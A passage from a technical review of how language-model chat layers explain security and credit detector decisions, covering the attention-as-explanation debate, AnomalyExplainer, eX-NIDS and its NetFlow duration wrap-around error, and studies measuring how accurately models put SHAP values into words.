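Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients and deletion but objected to the altered attention weights. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights by hand produces a network that nobody trained. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false, so attention can provide "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation".

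They proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They trained the network with the same weight on every word. On two news datasets it did almost as well as with learned attention, so attention there had little to explain.
- **Different random starts.** They retrained the same network several times to see how much attention varies by chance. For patients without diabetes in a set of hospital records, it varied a lot.
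- **A simpler network.** They gave the attention weights to a network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes records its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.75 with the learned weights and 0.40 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole new network to match the original's predictions with different attention. This was possible, but the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found by changing weights directly. On three of four datasets, the adversary's weights were also much less useful to the simpler network.

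The third test is the best evidence for attention, since arbitrary weights would not have helped another network. But it shows only that the weights contain information about which words matter for the task, without showing which words produced a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves conclude that the adversaries should make anyone looking for a single faithful interpretation cautious. They defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations.

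Later work has mostly moved towards experiments that change the model or its input. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review studies in which researchers switched off individual heads. Some heads with large attention weights were dispensable, and some that looked minor were essential. Kadem and Zheng consider attention diagrams useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need testing by intervention. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to get faithful importance scores for words when other methods exist for that purpose.

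### Where this leaves the log report

Both sides of the original dispute tested networks with a single attention mechanism close to the output, whereas AnomalyExplainer's RoBERTa has 144 heads in 12 layers. By the upper layers, the representation at the position of "block" may contain information from the whole record, so attention to that position is not necessarily attention to the word. Jain and Wallace's explanation for the poor agreement is therefore more worrying for RoBERTa, and averaging attention over all the layers does not correct the problem.

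Attention weights might be more faithful on log data, though. Jain and Wallace found that for patients with diabetes, where a few words were strong evidence for the diagnosis, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably. HDFS has few types of event, and an anomalous record may contain a word that is equally strong evidence, such as "exception". The report's top tokens could then be the ones the detector relied on, but this would have to be checked.

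One check would be to delete the top tokens, run RoBERTa again, and see whether its anomaly score falls further than when random tokens are deleted. *NLLog* (2026) applies similar tests to a different detector on HDFS. *Learning to Explain* (2026) points out that these tests are imperfect, because a text with missing words is unlike the text the model was trained on, and the model may compensate by using other words. Another check would be to retrain RoBERTa from a different random start and see whether the same tokens rank highest.

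They could also have compared the report with Captum's results. Captum's methods estimate importance from gradients or from changes to the input, so they address influence more directly than attention weights do. The system already included Captum, but it showed the results in a separate tab and didn't use them in the report's calculation. The documentation for *BertViz* recommends such methods to anyone who wants to know how the input affects predictions, and warns that showing attention "does not necessarily provide a direct explanation for predictions".

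Balasubramanian and colleagues justify their choice by arguing that SHAP and LIME do not capture the internal mechanisms and "attention flows" of transformers. This is true, but an analyst who asks why a record was flagged needs to know which parts of it mattered, and both methods can estimate that. *X-WAD* (2026) mentions a system called Sec2vec that used SHAP to score individual tokens in web traffic, with RoBERTa among the models it compared.

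### What 13 users thought

In the user study, 13 people uploaded logs, read the explanations, looked at the visualisations and filled in a questionnaire. Only one was a security analyst. The others were three software developers, three machine learning engineers or researchers, two system administrators, two students, a site reliability engineer and a teacher.

Ten participants found the chatbot easy or very easy to use. Seven said they somewhat trusted its predictions and one reported low trust. The paper reports full trust from two participants in its detailed results but from one in its closing summary. Seven participants did not use the visualisations or did not find them useful, while four found them very useful. Some of the dissatisfaction was with the software, since participants complained that Captum timed out and raw HTML appeared on the screen. The study therefore can't show whether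 they would have valued Captum's attributions if the Captum tab had worked.

Participants rated the suggested actions and the reasons for the anomaly as the most useful parts. The actions must have come from GPT-4o, and the reasons may have too, if participants meant the "possible causes" in the first text. Many found the attention reports too technical or poorly explained. One participant praised the chatbot for making the logs easier to understand, which is useful but doesn't show whether the detector's verdict was well founded. Participants may have based their trust largely on text that would have been the same for any detector that flagged the same record.

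The questionnaire measured opinions, and the authors did not score participants' decisions or include explanations they knew to be wrong.

A study in medicine also found that experts did not consider attention highlights very helpful. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to classify 200 research articles each, with words highlighted according to the last layer's attention, averaged over its heads. In the reported comparisons, the experts gave the highlights average helpfulness ratings between 1.57 and 2.58 out of 5, depending on article type and highlighting style. They rated the model's predicted probability above 4.

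RoBERTa also calculates a probability for each record, which AnomalyExplainer could show next to GPT-4o's severity rating. Unlike that rating, the probability comes from the detector, and it would let an analyst distinguish borderline alerts from confident ones. It would not show which words influenced the classification, and it would have favoured "normal" for the two anomalies that RoBERTa missed.

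## eX-NIDS: explanations written without any view of the detector

eX-NIDS explains why an intrusion detector flagged a network connection, but its chat layer receives nothing from inside the detector. HuntGPT supplied feature attributions and AnomalyExplainer supplied attention weights. eX-NIDS supplies only the record of the connection, the verdict and some background information, and the language model has to work out a reason from these. Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2025), in *eX-NIDS*, asked two experts to judge its explanations of 50 connections. Their study therefore measured whether the explanations were correct, which the evaluations of HuntGPT and AnomalyExplainer did not. It did not measure whether they were faithful.

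### What the prompt contains

The records are in NetFlow, a standard format in which routers summarise traffic. Each record, called a flow, covers the packets sent between two machines over a single connection. It gives the machines' addresses and ports, the duration, and counts of packets and bytes, but not the packets' contents. Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021), in *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets*, proposed 43 NetFlow fields as a common standard for research and converted four public collections of test traffic to it. Houssel and colleagues, who include two of these three authors, took their 50 flows from one of these collections, NF-CSE-CIC-IDS2018-v2.

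The basic prompt tells the language model that the intrusion detection system "has flagged the following NetFlow data as malicious". It then asks the model to explain why, citing specific values from the record, and lists the 43 fields. It includes no score, attribution or type of attack.

In earlier work, Houssel and colleagues had found that language models were poor at recognising malicious flows, and they reported that the models took nearly 7,000 times as long to run as a lightweight detector. They therefore left detection to the detector and used the language model only for explanation. They did not use SHAP because its results are hard to read without a background in machine learning and cannot include outside facts, such as an address's history of attacks.

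That history is useful to an analyst even if the detector never used it, but the analyst needs to know that it is separate evidence about the traffic. GPT-4's explanations instead begin with statements that the flow "is flagged as malicious" or "is considered malicious" because of the indicators that follow, so an analyst would naturally assume that the detector's decision was based on those indicators.

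The experiment may not have used a detector at all. Houssel and colleagues sampled flows labeled malicious in the dataset, and they name no detector that flagged them. Sarhan and colleagues had assigned those labels by comparing each flow's addresses, ports and protocol with a published list of the attacks. Without a detector's output, nobody could have tested whether the explanations were faithful.

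### Why a faithful explanation would be a coincidence

If two detectors flagged the same flow for different reasons, eX-NIDS would send the language model the same prompt in both cases, because nothing in the prompt depends on how the detector works. The explanation might happen to match one detector's reason, but it could not be faithful to both. A stronger language model would still have to guess the reason, though it could guess better, as GPT-5 did in the tests by Freitas and colleagues.

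Detectors trained on this dataset do differ in which features influence them most. Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021), in *Evaluating Standard Feature Sets Towards Increased Generalisability and Explainability*, trained a random forest and a neural network on it and used SHAP values to rank the features by influence. The two models shared only 13 of their top 20 features. Most of the shared features described TCP, the protocol that manages connections, or the "time to live" (TTL), a counter that each router lowers by one as it forwards a packet. The largest TCP window announced by the destination, which is the most data it was ready to receive at once, ranked first for the neural network and second for the random forest.

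These rankings are averages over many flows, so they do not show why either detector would flag a particular one. They do rule out some explanations. For example, neither detector could have flagged a flow because of its source address, since Sarhan and colleagues removed addresses and ports before training to stop the detectors from learning which machines the attackers had used.

Houssel and colleagues print two GPT-4 explanations of the same flow, one from the basic prompt and one from a prompt with added context. The basic explanation includes the TCP window size among its eight points. The explanation with context omits the window size and puts the source address first. If one of Sarhan's detectors had flagged this flow, the added context would have made the explanation less faithful on this point, although it made GPT-4's explanations more correct overall.

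A faithful explanation can also be marked as incorrect. Houssel and colleagues, for example, would score an explanation as incorrect if it called traffic malicious because of its high TTL, since a high TTL may just mean that the packets passed through few routers. Yet *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) describes a detector that labelled flows with a high maximum TTL as attacks and the rest as benign. It was trained on one of the other three converted datasets and tested on another, and every feature except the maximum TTL had a SHAP value of zero. It achieved an F1 score of 85.5%, presumably because the attackers' machines in those datasets tended to produce higher TTLs. For this detector, "flagged for its high TTL" would be the faithful explanation, and an analyst who read it would learn that the alert rested on a weak clue.

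### Three kinds of error

Houssel and colleagues sorted the mistakes that GPT-4 and Llama 3 made with the basic prompt into three categories:

- **Hallucinations** refer to values that are missing from the record or differ from it. One example cites TTLs of 254 and 255 as "unusually high".
- **Inconsistent references** come from not knowing what a field means. Llama 3 called the presence of packets between 256 and 512 bytes unusual and a possible attempt to avoid inspection. The field only counts packets in that size range, and the count can be zero.
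- **Misinterpretations** give the right value the wrong meaning. Llama 3 considered source port 54611 suspicious, but computers routinely pick a temporary port in this range when they open a connection.

To reduce these errors, eX-NIDS adds information to the end of the basic prompt, none of it from the detector. It defines all the fields and translates protocol numbers into names, so that 17 becomes UDP. It also looks up where the two addresses are located, whether threat databases list them, and which earlier connections involved them. These additions lengthen the average prompt from 461 to 2,308 tokens.

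### What the two experts found

The experts scored each explanation on three measures. *Explanation correctness* requires every argument to interpret the traffic properly. *Feature consistency* requires the explanation to use the fields according to their values and definitions, for example by giving throughput in bits rather than bytes per second. *Factual consistency* excludes invented or wrong facts, including wrong unit conversions. The last two measures are close to groundedness, although they also cover some general knowledge.

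The models were a GPT-4 version from November 2023 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 2024:

| Model and prompt | Explanation correctness | Feature consistency | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic | 40% | 96% | 78% |
| GPT-4, added context | 80% | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3, basic | 26% | 84% | 42% |
| Llama 3, added context | 36% | 100% | 90% |

The text of the paper puts Llama 3's gain in factual consistency at 38%, but the figures in its table give 48 percentage points.

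The added context raised GPT-4's correct explanations from 20 to 40 out of 50, too large a change to attribute to chance. Llama 3's rose from 13 to 18. Even if none of its explanations got worse, five changes in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in 16, so it is unclear whether the context improved Llama 3's correctness.

Llama 3's explanations were also often incorrect even when they were grounded. With the added context, all 50 used the fields consistently and 45 had their facts right, but only 18 were correct. This gap isn't visible in the paper's overall score, which averages the three measures. Llama 3's overall score rose by 25 points and GPT-4's by 19, although GPT-4's gain in correctness was four times as large.

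The correctness measure is strict, since one bad argument fails the whole explanation. If each explanation has eight arguments, and each argument has a 90% chance of being right, only 43% of explanations would pass. So a score can be low even when most of the arguments are sound. The strictness is still reasonable, because an analyst can't tell which of the eight arguments is wrong.

The scores depend on the experts' judgement, and Houssel and colleagues do not report how often the two agreed. They print both explanations for one flow, and this example suggests that some errors are easy to miss.

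### A 71-minute connection that probably lasted 47 milliseconds

These are some of the values in the printed flow:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Duration of the flow | 4,294,920 milliseconds |
| Duration in each direction | 47 milliseconds |
| Data sent by the client | 1,247 bytes in 11 packets |
| Data sent by the server | 2,406 bytes in 10 packets |
| Average throughput, client to server | 200,000 bits per second |
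| Average throughput, server to client | 400,000 bits per second |
| TCP flags | 27 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 put the long duration first and suggested it might indicate data theft or communication with an attacker's control server. With the added context, it converted the duration to "over 71 minutes" and described a persistent connection that might maintain unauthorised access.

The conversion is right, but the duration is almost certainly wrong. The following calculation uses only the printed values. A 32-bit counter can hold $2^{32}$ different values, and if it counts microseconds, it runs out after

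$$2^{32}\ \text{microseconds} = 4{,}294{,}967.296\ \text{milliseconds}$$

The flow's stated duration is 47 milliseconds less than this, and its duration in each direction is also 47 milliseconds. A counter of this kind cannot represent negative numbers. If a program subtracts the end time from the start time and gets −47 milliseconds, the counter wraps around to the top of its range and gives 4,294,920 milliseconds, the same value as printed.

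The throughput fields support this reading. One byte is eight bits, so over 47 milliseconds the rates are

$$\frac{1{,}247 \times 8}{0.047} \approx 212{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2{,}406 \times 8}{0.047} \approx 410{,}000$$

bits per second, which match the printed values if the software rounded them. Over 71 minutes, the rates would be about 2 and 4 bits per second. GPT-4's second explanation cites both the 71 minutes and the high throughput, which it says indicates a lot of data "in a short period". Both cannot be true of the same 3,653 bytes. Houssel and colleagues had noticed this weakness in their earlier work: language models treated each odd-looking field as a separate argument and struggled to relate the fields to each other.

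The way the records were made is also evidence against a 71-minute flow. Luay, Layeghy and colleagues (2025) produced a later version of the datasets by the same process. In *Temporal Analysis of NetFlow Datasets for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, they report that nProbe, the program that generates the records, exports flows in intervals of at most two minutes by default.

Similar faults have affected NetFlow elsewhere. On a Cisco forum, Trevor (2005) described flows that ended 4,294,967 seconds after they began, which is about $2^{32}$ milliseconds. Juniper Networks' *Correcting Flow Time Stamps* documents settings for repairing flow times after the NetFlow uptime counter overflows. The wrap-around in this dataset seems to have gone unreported. The original collection is known to contain wrongly divided and mislabelled flows, but *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for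 Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) attributes these to CICFlowMeter, a program that was not used in the NetFlow conversion.

Houssel and colleagues appear to have taken such durations at face value. Their example of a factual inconsistency is a model converting 4,294,964 milliseconds to 43 minutes "instead of the actual 71 minutes". That value is 3 milliseconds short of the same limit, so the flow probably lasted 3 milliseconds. An explanation that states 71 minutes is grounded, because the record contains that duration, but it is wrong about the connection. If the experts accepted arguments based on wrapped durations, the correctness scores are too high. Two such values in one short paper suggest that the fault is not rare, but we don't know how many of the 50 flows it affects.

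A detector might still have relied on the faulty field. If wrapped durations were more common in attacks than in ordinary traffic, a detector trained on this data could learn to treat them as a sign of an attack. If it did, "Flagged for its long duration" would be faithful, but the analyst would also need to know that the duration was probably an error. Flow duration was the most important feature for one neural network in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, though on a different dataset from the same family.

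### Ordinary traffic described as suspicious

The TCP flags are a simpler case. Each flag is a bit in a packet's header, and the record adds up the values of all the flags that occurred:

$$27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16$$

These are FIN, SYN, PSH and ACK. SYN opens a connection, ACK acknowledges data, PSH asks the receiver to pass data on immediately, and FIN closes the connection. A normal, completed web request accumulates all four.

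GPT-4 listed only SYN, FIN and ACK in both explanations, which would add up to 19, and called the combination unusual. With the basic prompt, it objected that SYN and FIN do not usually occur in the same packet. Sarhan and colleagues define the field as cumulative over the flow, so it doesn't show that they did. GPT-4 repeated the mistake with the longer prompt, despite the definitions in it, and again suggested that the flags might indicate scanning. Houssel and colleagues criticise the basic explanation for dwelling on trivial details such as the TCP flags, but don't mention that the improved explanation does so too.

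The second explanation should therefore fail the paper's standard for correctness. It may have been one of the 10 that failed, but Houssel and colleagues present it as an example of how the context helps.

The two explanations also contradict each other on packet size. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 wrote that there were few packets for the amount of data, which could mean that large packets were delivering an attack. With the added context, it wrote that a high number of small packets could mean reconnaissance. Of the 21 packets, 17 were at most 128 bytes long. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 also treated the use of port 80, the standard port for web traffic, as suspicious because attackers use it to blend in.

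The actual attack was a denial of service, not data theft or reconnaissance. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, the page for the original dataset, lists an attack for this pair of addresses on 16 February 2018 using Hulk, a tool that floods a web server with requests.

A single request from such a flood can look normal, and this one does. A client connects to a web server, exchanges less than 4 kilobytes with it, and closes the connection. The evidence for the attack is the number of similar requests, which no single flow record can show. The added context did include earlier connections between the same two machines. GPT-4 mentioned them but interpreted them as a sign of reconnaissance.

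The reputation of the source address, which GPT-4 listed first, may be irrelevant. GPT-4 wrote that the address was known for attempts to guess passwords for SSH, a remote login service. The dataset includes such an attack, but according to the dataset's schedule, it came from a different address. The experiment ran on Amazon's cloud, where addresses pass from one customer to another, so the bad reputation may come from someone who rented the address at another time.

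### A prompt that presupposes guilt

GPT-4 found something suspicious in almost every field partly because of the prompt's wording. The prompt includes the detector's verdict that the flow is malicious, along with instructions to explain why and cite supporting values. It doesn't include the option of replying that the record looks normal, which would have been the most accurate answer for much of this flow.

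All 50 flows came from real attacks, because Houssel and colleagues considered malicious flows the most relevant to industry. In a SOC, however, most alerts are false or have a harmless cause, so eX-NIDS still needs to be tested on ordinary flows that a detector has wrongly flagged. The explanations of the Hulk flow suggest that it would produce eight reasons for suspicion for those flows too, and an analyst who relied on them would have more trouble dismissing a false alarm than one who saw only the alert. The language model also cannot provide an independent second opinion, because its input includes the detector's verdict.

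*Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) reports how language models explained wrong verdicts in a different field, industrial sensor monitoring. Detectors decided whether an unusual reading came from the process, the instrument or corrupted data, and four small language models only had to put that decision and the evidence for it into words. The decision was wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents, and in all 26 the accepted explanations repeated the wrong cause. The models were following the prompt, which required them to name the cause the detectors had chosen, but this meant that a fluent explanation gave no warning that the verdict was wrong.

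Klymenko's system also automatically checks that every number in an explanation appears in the supplied data. This check would catch an invented TTL. If it allowed for unit conversion, it would miss the 71 minutes, because the faulty duration is in the record. Two explanations in Klymenko's sample passed the check even though they gave the 40 seconds between the first alarm and the decision as the length of time a sensor had been stuck.

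A prompt can let the language model decide whether an alert is a real attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one language model classifies an alert, another challenges the classification, and a third judges. The judge may decide that the alert is a false positive. It is instructed to base its confidence on the evidence, not on "how persuasive the arguments were", and to treat closing a real attack as a worse mistake than escalating a harmless event. This system reaches its own verdict, so it wouldn't reveal a detector's reasons. But eX-NIDS could also let its model report that a record contains no clear sign of an attack.

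### Giving the language model the decision path

Two years before eX-NIDS, Ziems, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a detector's actual reasoning in *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection* (2023). Their detector was a single decision tree that classified each flow using at most four yes-or-no questions about its features. It was 98.7% accurate on its test data.

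The prompt contained the whole tree in text form and the path that the flow had taken through it. For each question on the path, it gave the feature, the threshold, the flow's value, and how the training data divided between harmless traffic and threats. GPT-4 was asked to explain the result in simple terms. It could still misreport the path or add a reason that was not on it, but the prompt identified which features had mattered.

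Ziems and colleagues tested readers by asking what the detector would have done if a value had been different. In an invented example, a tree flags a flow because it lasted more than two seconds and contained fewer than five packets. A reader might be asked whether the result would have been the same if the flow had lasted one second. Readers could answer true, false or unsure. A program generated the questions from the thresholds on the tree's decision path.

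Ten evaluators, half with a background in machine learning and half in security, answered questions about 10 flows. They averaged 17.3 out of 25 with GPT-4's explanations, 39.5% higher than the 12.4 they averaged with template sentences generated from the path. Scores varied by about six points between evaluators, and there were only ten evaluators, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The template's low score is surprising, because its sentences listed the decisions the tree had made and so were faithful by construction. For comparison, guessing true or false at random would give an average score of 12.5. A faithful explanation is of little use to a reader who can't follow it, which is the best argument for having a language model rewrite it.

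Houssel and colleagues object that Ziems and colleagues did not rigorously check whether the explanations were correct. The objection is fair, and Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that their quiz measures the reader's understanding, not the explanation's correctness. But a reader who believed a wrong threshold would tend to get the question about it wrong, so the quiz provides indirect evidence of faithfulness, which the three eX-NIDS measures do not. An analyst who read that the Hulk flow came from a known attacker and lasted 71 minutes still could not say whether the detector would have flagged it from another address or with the correct duration.

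The method works less well for larger detectors. Ziems and colleagues found that the explanations got worse as the tree got deeper and the prompt got longer. The random forest that Sarhan and colleagues trained had 50 trees, so the prompt for each flow would have to include 50 paths, far too many to expect a clear explanation.

Klymenko's results suggest that a summary of the detector's evidence, though shorter, is no substitute for the decision itself. When the four language models identified the cause of an incident from the raw sensor readings, they were right in 5% to 41% of cases. When they were given the detectors' evidence but not their decision, they were right in 47% to 59%. The detectors were right in 90%. The evidence for corrupted data might include a line counting the values "outside the declared range, missing, or at a boundary value". The detectors identified all 100 such incidents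 correctly, but the language models more often blamed a failing instrument.

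## Tests of how accurately language models put SHAP values into words

A chat layer that receives the detector's attributions only has to put a table of numbers into words, not guess the detector's reasons. Some designers expect this restriction to keep its explanations faithful. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit for comparing attribution methods in which a language model only verbalises the scores, so that it does not offer its own account of a decision. Twenty users rated the toolkit, but before it included the language model.

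Researchers can test this step separately by comparing the language model's prose with the attributions in its prompt. Any disagreement is the language model's error, even if the attributions themselves are poor. In these tests, small models often reversed the direction of a feature's influence, while the best models rarely did. Most of the tests concern credit, education and employment, but security tools include the same step. In *Interpretable Anomaly-Based DDoS Detection in AI-RAN with XAI and LLMs* (2025), for example, a language model receives SHAP and LIME tables and explains why a detector reported a denial-of-service attack on a mobile network.

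### Rank, sign and value accuracy

To check a narrative, a language model first lists the features the narrative mentions and the rank, sign and value it gives for each. The rank is the feature's place in order of importance, the sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the score, and the value is what the record contains, such as four failed logins. A program then compares this list with the SHAP table.

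Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, calculate the share of matches separately for ranks, signs and values:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M}\mathbb{1}\,[x_j = x_j^*]$$

For sign accuracy, $M$ is the set of features for which the narrative states a sign, $x_j$ is the stated sign of feature $j$, and $x_j^*$ is its sign in the table. The bracket is 1 if the two signs agree and 0 if they don't.

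The invented session from the start of this report had a 40-gigabyte upload, a new device and four failed logins. A chat layer might write, "The detector flagged this session mainly because of four failed logins. A 400-gigabyte upload also raised the score, while the new device lowered it slightly."

| Feature | SHAP table | Narrative | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | 1st, +, 40 GB | 2nd, +, 400 GB | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
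| New device | 2nd, +, new | 3rd, −, new | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Failed logins | 3rd, +, four | 1st, +, four | Wrong | Right | Right |

Sign accuracy and value accuracy are both 67%, but rank accuracy is zero. Moving the failed logins to the front pushed the other two features down one place each, so one misplaced feature made all three ranks wrong. Rank accuracy can therefore understate how accurate a narrative is.

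The formula also ignores anything the narrative leaves out. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) checked an explanation written by phi-2, a small model from 2023. An applicant who earned $92,000 a year had asked to borrow the same amount, and the credit model predicted a 94% chance of default. The size of the loan had the largest attribution, about three times the next largest, but phi-2's explanation didn't mention it. The explanation gave the applicant's age, income, home ownership and plan to fund a business venture as the reasons for the high risk. According to the attributions, the age, the income and the venture had all lowered the risk.

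Pratama and Tseng therefore propose a coverage check, which requires the narrative to name the most important feature. They also check that every feature the narrative names was in the list given to the language model. They audited only this one narrative, so their result shows that such errors can happen but not how often they do.

None of these checks covers the reasons a language model adds. If the narrative had called the failed logins "a common sign of password guessing", the scores would all have been the same.

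### Templates and free prose

A template avoids the translation problem because a programmer writes the sentence in advance and a program inserts the feature names and numbers. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) compared template answers with answers from an OpenAI model, which the paper calls GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another.

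They took 20 exchanges from an earlier study in which people had questioned a system about its credit and diabetes predictions. Five exchanges concerned SHAP values, and the rest concerned three other types of explanation. Nine experts in AI and 11 laypeople rated pairs of answers on a scale from 1 to 5, but only three of the experts and four of the laypeople completed all 20 exchanges. Their average ratings for factual correctness were:

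| Type of explanation | Experts: template | Experts: model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| What would change the decision | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Background knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |

The experts saw no loss of accuracy when the model rephrased background knowledge, which was already in prose, and the largest loss when it rephrased SHAP values. The laypeople's ratings of the two kinds of answer did not differ significantly for any type of explanation.

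Both groups still preferred the model's answers overall, and the laypeople preferred them even for SHAP values. Across all types, the experts rated the model's answers 4.19 for usefulness and the templates 2.94. Feustel and colleagues acknowledge that some templates were technical and badly worded, which may partly explain the preference.

The low SHAP rating is weak evidence about how often language models make such errors. It comes from five exchanges and 20 expert ratings, and the raters often disagreed about factual correctness. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For factual correctness, it was 0.02 among the three experts who agreed most with each other, and 0.30 for the SHAP exchanges alone. A technical fault also prevented some participants from seeing the SHAP charts.

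The design of the charts caused some of the errors. To help laypeople, the system flipped the axis so that positive bars always pointed towards a good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the language model sometimes went back to the usual reading. A similar mix-up could easily happen in security, because anomaly scores don't all run in the same direction. The Isolation Forest detector in the widely used scikit-learn library gives lower scores to more anomalous records, so a negative SHAP value for that score means the feature made the record look more suspicious. A tool could avoid the problem by converting every attribution to "more suspicious" or "less suspicious" before the language model receives it.

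### Five models and 400 unfavourable decisions

Van den Bulck and colleagues ran a much larger test in October 2026. They trained random forests on four public datasets and took 100 unfavourable decisions from each: refused loans, denied promotions, compulsory remedial classes and rejected law school applications. Five language models explained every decision. Each prompt contained the person's data, averages for people with favourable decisions, the predicted probability, the decision threshold, and the three features with the largest SHAP values.

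A sixth model, Grok 4.20, extracted the ranks, signs and values without access to the correct answers. The authors checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 completely correct. The average accuracies over the four datasets were:

| Language model | Values | Signs | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
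| Ministral 14B (December 2025) | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

All five models copied values well, so a narrative can get every number right and still get the direction of influence wrong. An analyst who checks the numbers against the log would miss this error.

Each narrative covers three features, so it has three chances for a sign error. If sign errors occurred independently, about 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's narratives would contain at least one, compared with 16% for GPT-4.1 and 64% for GPT-4o mini. At 100 alerts a day, an analyst using Claude Sonnet 4.6 would get about four explanations that reverse the direction of at least one feature's influence. Newer models than these five were available by October 2026 and may well do better.

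In 86% of the sign errors, the language model blamed the unfavourable decision on a feature that had helped the person. The two small models did this with more than half of the favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors "plausible falsehoods" and identify two ways they arise.

GPT-4o mini's prior expectations overrode the SHAP values. In the employee data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the person's favour. GPT-4o mini said the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, reasoning that more experience goes with stability and commitment. In the credit data, having no current account and having a "critical" credit history both lowered the predicted risk, although they sound like warning signs. GPT-4o mini never described either effect correctly. It also ranked the applicant's account status first whatever its SHAP value,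 apparently because a bank would be expected to check it first.

**The language models sometimes misstated facts to fit the decision.** For a third of the students, all three leading features had pushed the prediction towards passing, but the system still assigned remedial classes. In these cases, Ministral and Mistral Large described good features as bad ones, writing that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the data itself. It wrote that employees who had received outside job offers had received few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

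The students' case seems paradoxical, but the additivity of SHAP values explains it. The authors had set the threshold for remedial classes at a 10% predicted chance of failure. Suppose the base value is 0.40 and the three leading features contribute −0.08, −0.06 and −0.05, while the others cancel out:

$$0.40 - 0.08 - 0.06 - 0.05 = 0.21$$

This invented student is well above the threshold, although every leading feature helped. A faithful explanation would include both facts and the high base value from which the prediction started. The prompt, as Van den Bulck and colleagues describe it, did not include the base value, so the language model had little basis for that explanation.

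A SOC that sets a low threshold to avoid missing attacks could see such alerts. The prompt is worded as if the flagged activity were malicious, as in eX-NIDS, but including the base value would at least give the language model an accurate reason to report.

Van den Bulck and colleagues mainly studied whether the errors affected some groups more than others. In the employee data, GPT-4o mini gave the right sign for the most important feature in 70% of the men's cases but only 37% of the women's, because more of the women had one to five years of experience, the value that triggered the error. Explanations of alerts could have the same problem. If an ordinary habit of one department lowers the detector's score but a language model describes it as suspicious, every alert about that department could come with the same wrong reason. An analyst who saw that reason repeatedly might take it for a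 known pattern.

### What carries over to security

None of the error rates so far comes from security, and they may not apply to it directly. A language model explaining a security alert would still have to describe a table of features, values and signed attributions, however. The main cause of error is probably the same too, because a security detector can also contradict common expectations. Suppose that staff on one network often mistype their passwords, while intruders use stolen ones and get in at the first attempt. Failed logins would then lower the detector's score, but a language model that associates them with attacks might report that they raised it.

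Reviewing a bank's fraud alerts is closer to a SOC's work. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that looks for customers who move stolen money for criminals. For each alert, the system gives a language model the ten features with the largest SHAP values, and the model writes a list of red flags for the analysts.

Evaluators rated the factual accuracy of explanations for 20 alerts without knowing which model had written each one. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 4.20, Qwen3-Next-80B 3.65 and Gemma 3 27B 2.55. The most common errors were exaggerating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio between money received and money paid out. In the invented session, a tenfold exaggeration would turn the new device's contribution of 0.05 into 0.50, making it look almost as important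 as the upload.

Analysts at the bank valued the explanations because they helped them judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. A wrong explanation could do the most harm at this stage, since it might persuade an analyst not to investigate. All 20 alerts in the test concerned confirmed cases, so the ratings don't cover explanations of false alarms.

ExAI5G, the 5G system from Oulu, is the only security case here with scores for individual language models. Sheikhi and colleagues tested four models on 20 records and scored their "attribution faithfulness" at 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.98 for Phi-4 14B and 0.99 for Qwen 2.5 14B. The attributions came from Integrated Gradients, not SHAP.

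These scores can't be compared with the sign accuracies above. The program only checks whether words such as "high" and "low" match the sign of the attribution, and the prompt tells the language model to choose its words by that sign, so the models could score well by following the instruction. For one record of ordinary traffic, three models called a time of 519 seconds "low" because its attribution was negative, while Llama 3.1 called it "high".

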